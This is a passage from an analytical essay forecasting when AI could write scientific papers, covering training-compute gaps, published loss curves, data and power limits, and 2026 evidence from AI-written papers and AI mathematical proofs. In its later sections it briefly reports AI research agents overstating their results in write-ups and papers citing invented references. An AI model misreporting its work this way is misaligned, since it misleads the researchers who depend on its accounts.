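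On this account, OpenAI's progress before 2026 came mostly from better use of output tokens, and pretraining contributed more afterwards. The indices could then keep rising steadily while the source of the improvement changed. This fits the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, but it is still a hypothesis, and METR says such notes receive less review than its full reports. Measurement problems could also explain part of the mismatch. According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's loss curve might be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges its test set is small.

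The Chinchilla law projects only how well models predict text. If the hypothesis is right, forecasting when an AI can write papers also requires projecting how much models gain from each additional token of reasoning.

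## How close had training compute and loss come by the end of 2026?

In Patel's 2023 essay, the Skeptic estimated that training a model to write scientific papers would take 10^35 FLOP, about nine orders of magnitude more than the largest training runs at the time. By the end of 2026, that figure was still more than eight orders of magnitude above any known run. Developers had improved their models mostly through better algorithms, better data and reinforcement learning. Counting the gains from algorithms and data reduces the gap to six or seven orders of magnitude, and nearly closes it for some of the lower estimates in earlier sections.

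### Physical compute

Companies rarely publish how much compute they use. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that xAI had trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest figure for any known model at the time. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The total includes RL (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), so pretraining alone used even less.

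Other laboratories may use more compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic's largest models may also be exceptions to its statement that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that Anthropic's next big model, due to start pretraining in January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27. These guesses are rough, because Anthropic's statement had just led Nesov to consider that an earlier guess about the Opus 4 models might be four times too high.

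The inputs to Epoch's 2023 forecasting model implied larger runs. With the May 2023 inputs, the simplified calculation from the section on dates gives about 4 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest run of 2026. With the faster spending growth that Epoch adopted in October 2023, it gives about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The known and guessed figures are much closer to the May result.

A lack of money doesn't explain the shortfall. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and almost $10 billion from July to September 2026. Even at 2023 prices, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $250 million, less than 1% of a year's spending at the 2026 rate. Most of the compute goes to other uses, such as serving customers, running experiments, and producing synthetic data.

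Kaplan thinks this could continue. As AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP for a single training run. Physical compute would then never come close to 10^35 FLOP, and any progress towards that threshold would have to come from using compute more efficiently.

### Better algorithms and better data

Forecasters count such improvements as gains in effective compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 5.3.

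Several other estimates are close to this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about fourfold a year, and an estimate of about threefold that Gundlach and colleagues derived from falling prices. Others are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by another team led by Ho, puts the gain at about sixfold a year. A commenter on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* calculated that part of the post's data implied a 16- to 26-fold annual fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, and thought that range reasonable or slightly high.

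The higher estimates mostly measure benchmark scores, whereas the Direct Approach depends on improvements in loss. A developer who chooses training text to improve a model's mathematics may raise its test scores a lot without making it much better at predicting ordinary writing. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), a post from Redwood Research, guesses that improvements in loss alone had been somewhat below threefold a year over the previous two or three years, partly because companies had shifted attention to RL and better data. The lower figure is therefore better for measuring progress towards 10^35 FLOP, and sixfold is a generous upper estimate.

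Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two sources of progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of training text. They paired recipes with collections from different years and trained models on these pairings, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest was from OLMo-2, an open model. The collections ranged from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to much larger ones filtered by programs trained to recognise useful text.

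At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding a model effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. A newer dataset therefore helped old and new recipes by similar amounts. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the other estimates.

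Patel and Han couldn't use loss to compare models trained on different text, so they averaged scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Their result therefore doesn't measure how much closer the models came to the scaling law's floor. They also warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. They think better model designs helped mainly by making large training runs possible, because they prevented failures that are rare in small runs. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP would not measure most of that benefit.

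### Do the gains depend on scale?

Some improvements help large models more than small ones. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests of several techniques on a small version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three techniques that work at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer design cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, but by much less at small scale. Josephson estimates that such scale-dependent improvements account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain.

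Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also says that many past improvements reduced loss more at larger scales. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that a handful of these improvements may account for much of the measured gain, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

This affects the forecast in two opposite ways. First, past measurements would understate how much compute the same techniques save in a much larger run. Suppose a technique cuts the compute needed 3-fold at 10^20 FLOP and 30-fold at 10^25 FLOP. If the saving keeps growing at that rate, a result that used to need 10^35 FLOP would need about 10^32, whereas a constant 30-fold saving would lower the requirement only to about 10^33.5. Second, part of the measured annual gain would have come from developers scaling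 up, so annual gains should shrink if runs stop growing.

According to Josephson, Tom Davidson (whose model of AI automating research appeared in the section on dates) objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer groups can afford frontier runs. Anthropic's figures partly support this, since the company kept advancing the frontier with models that used less than 10^26 FLOP. But 10^26 FLOP is still ten million times the largest budget in Patel and Han's experiments, so Anthropic could already use most of the techniques that only work at scale.

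### The gap in effective compute

The scaling law in the Direct Approach describes training as it was in 2022. Over the four years to 2026, threefold annual gains in training efficiency compound to a factor of 81, and sixfold gains to about 1,300. A run of 10^26 physical FLOP was therefore equivalent to between 10^27.9 and 10^29.1 FLOP with 2022 methods. The table shows how many orders of magnitude this falls short of several versions of the requirement.

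| Version of the requirement | FLOP | Gap with threefold gains | Gap with sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's figure | 10^35 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Refitted law, average paper, slowdown 10 | 10^32.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Refitted law, 21,000 tokens, slowdown 53 | 10^31.8 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Original law, average paper, slowdown 53 | 10^30.6 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Refitted law, average paper, slowdown 53 | 10^28.6 | 0.7 | none |

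The last row combines the corrected scaling law with the median slowdown from Epoch's staff poll and puts the threshold within the range developers had already reached. Its calculation is as legitimate as the first row's. The choice of judge and constants affects how close developers appear to the threshold more than all the progress between 2022 and 2026 does.

The refitted law also implies how much text a judge would need to identify a model with a given effective compute. At 10^27.9 to 10^29.1 FLOP, it gives a reducible loss of about 0.029 to 0.018 nats per token. A judge with a slowdown of 10 would then need roughly 800 to 1,300 tokens, which is one or two pages. A judge with a slowdown of 53 would need about 4,300 to 7,000 tokens, a range that includes the average paper's length of 5,600 tokens.

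The calculation makes several assumptions, most of which make the models look better than they are. It treats all 10^26 FLOP as pretraining, although Anthropic's total includes RL. It also assumes that each run splits its compute between parameters and text to minimize loss. But Patel and Han say developers overtrain frontier models by up to 100 times relative to the Chinchilla rule, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run afterwards. Under the refitted law, a model with 100 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter has a reducible loss about 35% higher than a compute-optimal model trained with the same compute. A compute-optimal model could reach that higher loss with a fifth of the compute.

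The sum also assumes that the gains are the same size at every scale and reduce the need for both text and compute. Its starting point could be too low, since Nesov's guess for Fable 5 would add half an order of magnitude. The sum also leaves out the benefits of RL, which were very roughly a factor of 150 in the earlier comparison of GPT-4o and o3.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Published losses might measure the gap more directly, because they show how well the models predict text without requiring assumptions about algorithms. In November 2026 OpenAI published losses for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 and one unreleased model, all measured on the same sample of its private code.

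The losses hardly changed for years and then fell quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to them, which meet in February 2026. Before then the loss fell by about 0.022 nats per token a year, and afterwards by about 0.156, about seven times as fast. The second line was fitted to less than a year of data, and 机器之心 reports METR's range for the speed-up as about 4 to 10 times. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and the unreleased model, which METR left out of the fit, reached 0.732. If the new rate continues, the loss of OpenAI's models will enter the range of 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects further major abilities, within about four months. At the old rate it would take one and a half to two and a half years.

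Steady growth in effective compute can't produce a bend like this. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by a little less than the one before, so the curve should flatten over time. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute must grow at least seven times as fast. If OpenAI's effective compute had been tripling every year, it would have had to start growing about 2,200-fold a year, or about 17-fold if it had been growing by only 50% a year.

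This arithmetic makes it likely that something had been holding OpenAI's pretraining back. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Later models made use of the extra chips. By gw's estimate, about five or six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2, long enough for another large run.

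gw doesn't claim that this is definitely right, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out. It predicts that the fall will slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Averaged over the whole period from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year, which may be a better guide to the long-run rate than either of METR's lines.

Other explanations are possible. Nesov suspects that both OpenAI and Anthropic keep training existing models on more text, so some of the points may be later versions of the same model rather than new runs. AI might also have begun to speed up pretraining research, as McCandlish expects it to. Or, as Toby Ord suggested, the models may have improved mainly on code, because developers have been putting more code into their training data and OpenAI tests only on code. Ivanov found that losses on code, web text and other writing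 were strongly correlated among open models, and concluded that testing on code rather than other text probably doesn't matter much. However, OpenAI's mix of training data could have changed more than those of the open models.

METR's later hypothesis about output tokens, which Techkoll describes, doesn't help to choose between these explanations because it is about the capability indices, not the fall in loss.

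### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic published its own series two weeks after OpenAI. 机器之心 gives the figures, most of which appear below.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
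| Best internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves can be compared. One way to do this is by percentage change. Anthropic's loss fell by about 7% a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 10% a year from there to Fable 5.2. OpenAI's fell by about 2.5% a year before the break and by nearly 20% a year after it.

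Among released models, Anthropic's curve bends only modestly. This supports gw's account, since a breakthrough available to the whole industry should have bent both companies' curves. But if the series ends with Anthropic's best internal model instead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's loss fell at about 17% a year after April, close to OpenAI's new rate. That model might be a single large step, and a few more months of data would help show whether Anthropic's trend has changed too.

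### Why the losses can't be placed on the Chinchilla curve

We can't use the Chinchilla law to measure how far these models are from the target of 0.0041 nats above the floor, because both series are already far below that floor, which is 1.69 in the original version and 1.82 in the refit. They are lower because the test text is different and much of it is easy to predict, not because the models have beaten the entropy of English. Code repeats names, follows strict rules of grammar and contains many standard passages.

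The units also differ. Loss is an average per token, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a passage equally well but one splits it into 30% more tokens, that model's loss per token will be 23% lower. Converting both losses to nats per character, as Ivanov did for the open models, would remove this difference but not the difference in text.

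The harder problem is that nobody outside the companies knows the floor for either test set, and the companies may not know it either. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60 nats, OpenAI's best model has a reducible loss of 0.132 nats, and with the refitted exponent it would need about 10^8.5 times as much effective compute to get within 0.0041 nats of the floor. If the floor is 0.70 nats, the reducible loss is only 0.032 nats and the factor is about 10^5, more than three orders of magnitude smaller.

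Estimating the floor requires knowing how much compute went into each model, but OpenAI plotted loss against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the chart but wanted to see it with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Even that would give a single clean curve only if the models had all used similar algorithms and data, which is unlikely over four years.

### Is there enough text?

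Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and for training on the same text more than once, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The 10^18 tokens needed for a run of 10^35 FLOP would be more than 3,000 times the central estimate. Under the refitted law, training would need about 100 times the stock with a slowdown of 10, and about 300 trillion tokens with a slowdown of 53, which is almost exactly the central estimate.

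These requirements assume 2022 methods. If algorithmic gains reduce the text needed in the same way as the compute, there only has to be enough text for the smaller physical run. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a stock of 300 trillion tokens is enough for a compute-optimal run of about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, some 300 times larger than most Claude runs. Overtraining uses up the stock at a much smaller run size. A 10^26 FLOP run needs about 18 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio, but about 180 trillion at 100 times that ratio.

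Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text, but the benefit of further repetition shrinks quickly. Patel and Han note that very strict filtering leaves so little text that a developer has to repeat it dozens of times, which gives worse results than using a larger collection of lower average quality.

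Laboratories also train models on a lot of synthetic data, which is text generated by models. Patel and Han didn't test whether it can replace new human text, but they call the question crucial because so much past progress came from data. In mathematics and programming, software can check the generated text, so a model can learn from correct solutions that no person wrote. That should improve its abilities, but it might do little to make its writing match human writing more closely, which is what the Direct Approach measures. A model trained on another model's prose also learns that model's habits.

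### How large could a run be by 2030?

Power and chips already allow training runs much larger than those in the Claude figures. A typical Nvidia chip in new data centres in 2026 can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and draws about two kilowatts, including its share of cooling. A one-gigawatt campus can power 500,000 of them. Running at 40% of their maximum speed for 100 days, they would perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

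At that efficiency, a physical run of 10^35 FLOP would take more than 6,000 times the world's current electricity output for 100 days. Four years of sixfold algorithmic gains a year would reduce this to about five times the world's output, which is still infeasible. A requirement of 10^30.6 FLOP would take 0.7 gigawatts after four years of sixfold annual gains, which a single campus could supply. With threefold annual gains it would take about 11 gigawatts, which is comparable to the power supply of a large city and would probably require several campuses.

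Chip production supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped TPUs, Google's AI chips, with as much computing power as 2 million of Nvidia's H100s. At 40% of their maximum speed, these chips could perform about 7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. But laboratories can't devote all their chips to one run, because they also need chips to serve paying customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for running models was growing much faster than the supply of chips.

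According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the data-centre trend lasts until the end of 2030 and training runs grow with it, a 10^26 FLOP run would grow to about 10^28 FLOP. Including eight years of threefold to sixfold annual efficiency gains since 2022 gives 10^31.9 to 10^34.3 effective FLOP. That would meet or nearly meet every requirement in the table except Patel's and, at the slower rate of gains, the refitted law's 10^32.6.

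In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI projected in more detail that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030, with electricity the tightest limit and chip production the next. With the same algorithmic gains, that run would amount to 10^33.1 to 10^35.5 effective FLOP, and the upper end exceeds even Patel's figure. Reaching the upper end would require the compute needed for a given loss to fall sixfold every year, but the loss-based estimates suggest threefold or less. At the Chinchilla ratio, the run would also need about 800 trillion tokens, well over twice the estimated stock of human text.

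The projection describes what developers could build, but they may have little reason to build it if Kaplan is right that they can stay at the frontier with 10^26 FLOP per run. If runs stayed at that size until 2030, effective compute would then be between 10^29.8 and 10^32.2 FLOP, and all of the growth would come from better methods.

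## Can AI systems already write research papers?

AI systems have written papers that passed peer review, and in 2026 they solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. By then, no known training run had come within eight orders of magnitude of 10^35 FLOP. But when researchers gave AI agents two open-ended questions, experts rejected both of the resulting papers.

These results seem to conflict because "able to write a scientific paper" can mean three things. It can mean that at least one of a system's papers has passed peer review, that the system has produced a result experts value (whether or not anyone can read it as a paper), or that the system writes good papers on most attempts. Patel's Skeptic sets the third standard by asking for an AI that is "reliable".

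Scientists' papers often fail too, so "most attempts" should be read loosely. A fair standard is that a system does about as well as a competent research group working on the same question. Measuring that requires data on failed attempts as well as successes, and developers rarely report the failures.

### Papers that passed peer review

The best-known case comes from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes research ideas, searches the literature, writes and runs the code for experiments, and writes up the results. With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-written, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and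 the other two fell short. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as agreed beforehand.

The system generated about 40 ideas, and people picked three of them. The system then ran the whole process several times for each idea, and people picked the best manuscript for each. Nobody edited the text, the code or the results, but this selection hides most of the failures, so the result doesn't mean that the system succeeds one time in three. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether the system could get at least one paper through review, not how often it could.

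The workshop's bar for acceptance was also fairly low. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference. At a 70% rate, three typical submissions have a 78% chance of at least two acceptances. So the system probably did a little worse than human authors even after the selection, although three papers are too few to be sure. The team's own researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

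The successful paper reports that a technique meant to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts didn't work. This suited the workshop, which was looking for interesting negative results. But when the team checked the code, it found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%, which could make the results unreliable. The paper also misinterpreted one of its own charts. The reviewers mainly criticized other things, such as the narrow range of experiments. A judge who isn't perceptive could miss similar flaws under the Direct Approach.

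Other companies had similar successes in 2025. According to R&D World, ICLR workshops accepted three of four submissions by Carl, a system from Autoscience. A workshop later accepted a full-length paper by Carl in which people had edited only the citations and formatting. Intology's system Zochi got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The main proceedings have a higher standard than a workshop, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that people helped to prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers.

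The largest sample comes from Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025 that required an AI to be the main author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, 253 of them complete. Three language models reviewed each complete submission, and a human expert also reviewed each of the 79 with the best scores. The organisers accepted 48 papers.

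The human co-authors had to state how much of the work the AI had done at each stage. Papers for which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but 14.9% of acceptances. About 7 of these 59 papers were accepted (12%), compared with about 21% of the rest. Human involvement may have improved the papers, or stronger research teams may have done more of the work themselves. An automated check also flagged at least one possibly invented reference in more than half of the submissions.

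A single acceptance is weak evidence, even at a good conference. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments by NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Automated systems can also produce papers cheaply. If a weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten of them has an 89% chance of at least one acceptance to announce.

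### Papers graded by AI reviewers

Some newer systems have been rated much higher, but by AI reviewers. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that works on research problems without human help. It beat the best human method on 86 of 107 problems from recent publications. Two AI reviewers gave its papers higher average ratings than they gave to papers that ICLR and NeurIPS had recently accepted. Nam and colleagues also re-ran the code to confirm the reported numbers and found that none of the papers' 1,814 references was invented, a big improvement on Agents4Science.

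These are impressive results for improving on known methods, but every problem came from a published paper, so people had already found a question worth asking, a method to beat and a way to measure success.

The ratings are also hard to interpret. One of the two AI reviewers was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. It recommended accepting early drafts of the papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study, but human experts firmly rejected the final versions. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise concludes that this reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation".

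AI reviewers may still become more common. A workshop at NeurIPS (2026) has a track for AI-led papers and a trial of public AI reviews. Its organisers mention another new conference where AI agents run the entire reviewing process.

### Results that experts value

Results from 2026 in mathematics and computer science are much stronger evidence of what AI can do. On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation, found by its AI, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This was the conjecture that the time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of simple logical conditions. Many results in computer science had assumed the hypothesis. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a programming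 language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

A month later OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations. Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) that decades of work had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and that many researchers expected the true value to be 2. The proof therefore gave a faster method and showed that many researchers had been wrong about the exponent.

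On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in that language. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had verified every step. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had also just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September.

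The Riemann proof was a collaboration between Alpöge and Claude, unlike Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting in an easier setting and then moving to another where it seemed possible to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a key suggestion in the later part of the argument.

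The proof also isn't a scientific paper in any ordinary sense. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't have an explanation of why that they can follow.

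These are a few of many such cases. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. Because the ranking depends on what mathematicians wrote about, AI companies couldn't raise the count by announcing solutions to obscure problems. Counterexamples, which can be easier to search for than general proofs, made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

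OpenAI contributed many of these solutions on 6 October, when it released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. It estimates, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI said that finding ten earlier results, announced in August, cost roughly $2,000 in total.

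Experts valued the October results. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens calls them "almost unbelievable" and says he had thought of one as science fiction. Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two completely different problems, and describes both as deeply creative.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical uses for the results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do new things with them, some of practical value. That is a reason to care whether AI systems can explain their results in a readable paper, even when a computer has already confirmed them.

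### Why checkable answers help

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to get those 372 results, according to Leech and colleagues. About 234 of the results are full solutions, which is 6% of the problems posed. That is a very high rate for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, but it isn't reliable in the ordinary sense. OpenAI could accept such a low rate because a checker rejects failed proofs before anyone has to read them. When results are easy to check, a developer can publish only the ones that pass, and nearly all of those can be right even if the system usually fails.

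OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for only 42% of the 372 problems. By 10 October the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

Checking also lets a model build arguments far longer than it could write correctly in one pass. If each of the 17 million lines in the Riemann proof had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an undetected mistake, the chance of a flawless proof would be about one in 24 million. With Lean, the model can find each mistake and try again. These checks also help during RL.

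A proof checker still can't tell whether the formal statement it checks matches the intended theorem. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts must confirm that the theorem proved in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis. But reading a theorem's statement and definitions is far less work than reading the whole proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, two groups that support the use of Lean, endorsed the proof the day after the announcement.

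Empirical papers have no equivalent of a proof checker, and reviewers are a poor substitute. Lu and colleagues tested an automated reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR in 2025. It approved 83% of the accepted papers but also 52% of the rejected ones. Suppose one in ten of an AI system's drafts deserves acceptance, and the system submits only those that this reviewer approves. The share of good papers would rise from 10% to only 15%. With reviewers as strict as the human ones at NeurIPS, who approved 48% of the papers that another committee accepted and 17% of those it rejected, the share would rise to 24%. A reliable proof checker would raise it to almost 100%.

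### Good papers on most attempts

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on open-ended research without using automatic scoring or ordinary peer review. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, gave each to an AI agent, and asked scientists who had written those papers to grade the results. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The graders had spent months thinking about the same questions.

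One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing power for experiments and full web access. It could also have another agent and outside tools review its drafts.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments and checks without help on the research itself. The people running the study fixed one bug in the agents' software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

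But the papers were bad, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those the scientists had first tried, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after only five. The other tested a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The grader called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

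The reviewing agent didn't recommend acceptance in any of about fifteen rounds, and it identified many of the weaknesses that the human graders later raised. The other agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of changing the experiments. They also exceeded the conference's page limit. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a lack of money or time doesn't explain the failures. Lu and colleagues found that when the AI Scientist used more compute per paper, their automated reviewer gave its papers better scores, but extra compute can't help an agent that leaves it unused or uses it on a poor idea.

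The study tested only two questions, and a system that succeeded half the time would fail both in a quarter of such tests. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. But scores of 1 and 2 aren't close to passing, and the agents' own reviewers agreed that the papers weren't good enough. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software to run the agent, produced nearly all the same failures. Both questions were meant to represent work at a top conference, so an agent might do better on more routine research.

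Epoch AI tested a narrower skill in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, which already had information about the human method, did better but didn't fully solve the task.

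This result shows that a measurable goal isn't always enough, because the models could run experiments to see whether a method helped but still had to think of a good one. Starting from published methods may have made it easier for ScientistTwo to succeed on 86 of 107 problems. The overstated results matter too, because a scientist who has to repeat every experiment before trusting a paper saves much less time by delegating the work.

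Models also seem weak at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 5 points, so the model was only slightly better than chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November). Two scored near chance and one scored below it. The test has too few pairs to show that newer models are worse, but their scores show no sign of the rapid improvement seen in mathematics.

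*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) let an agent choose its research questions entirely by itself and write five complete papers without research input from people. AI reviewers judged the papers good enough or borderline for a workshop, but below the standard of a main conference, and rated them low on novelty and generality. Nobody had calibrated these reviewers against human decisions, so the papers' true quality is uncertain. The study concludes that such agents most need to improve at formulating questions that matter.

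### What the results mean for the forecast

Barnett and Besiroglu meant their estimate of 10^35 FLOP as an upper bound, but Patel's Skeptic treated it as a requirement. Models trained with many orders of magnitude less compute have now produced major mathematical results, which counts against treating the estimate as a requirement. These results are consistent with an upper bound of 10^35 FLOP, but they don't show that it is correct, because they would fit a bound of 10^32 or 10^40 equally well.

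Nobody has demonstrated that AI can write papers reliably, which is what the Skeptic asked for, so one could still defend the requirement. But the figure was so high because a model was supposed to need an extremely low loss to keep a paper-length argument sound. Claude and Alpöge completed the Riemann proof, which is thousands of times longer than a paper, by using a proof checker instead of relying on an extremely low loss. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed mostly because they ran weak experiments, gave up on good ideas too early and didn't act on criticism. Better pretraining might fix these problems, but we can't use the scaling law to estimate how much compute that would take.

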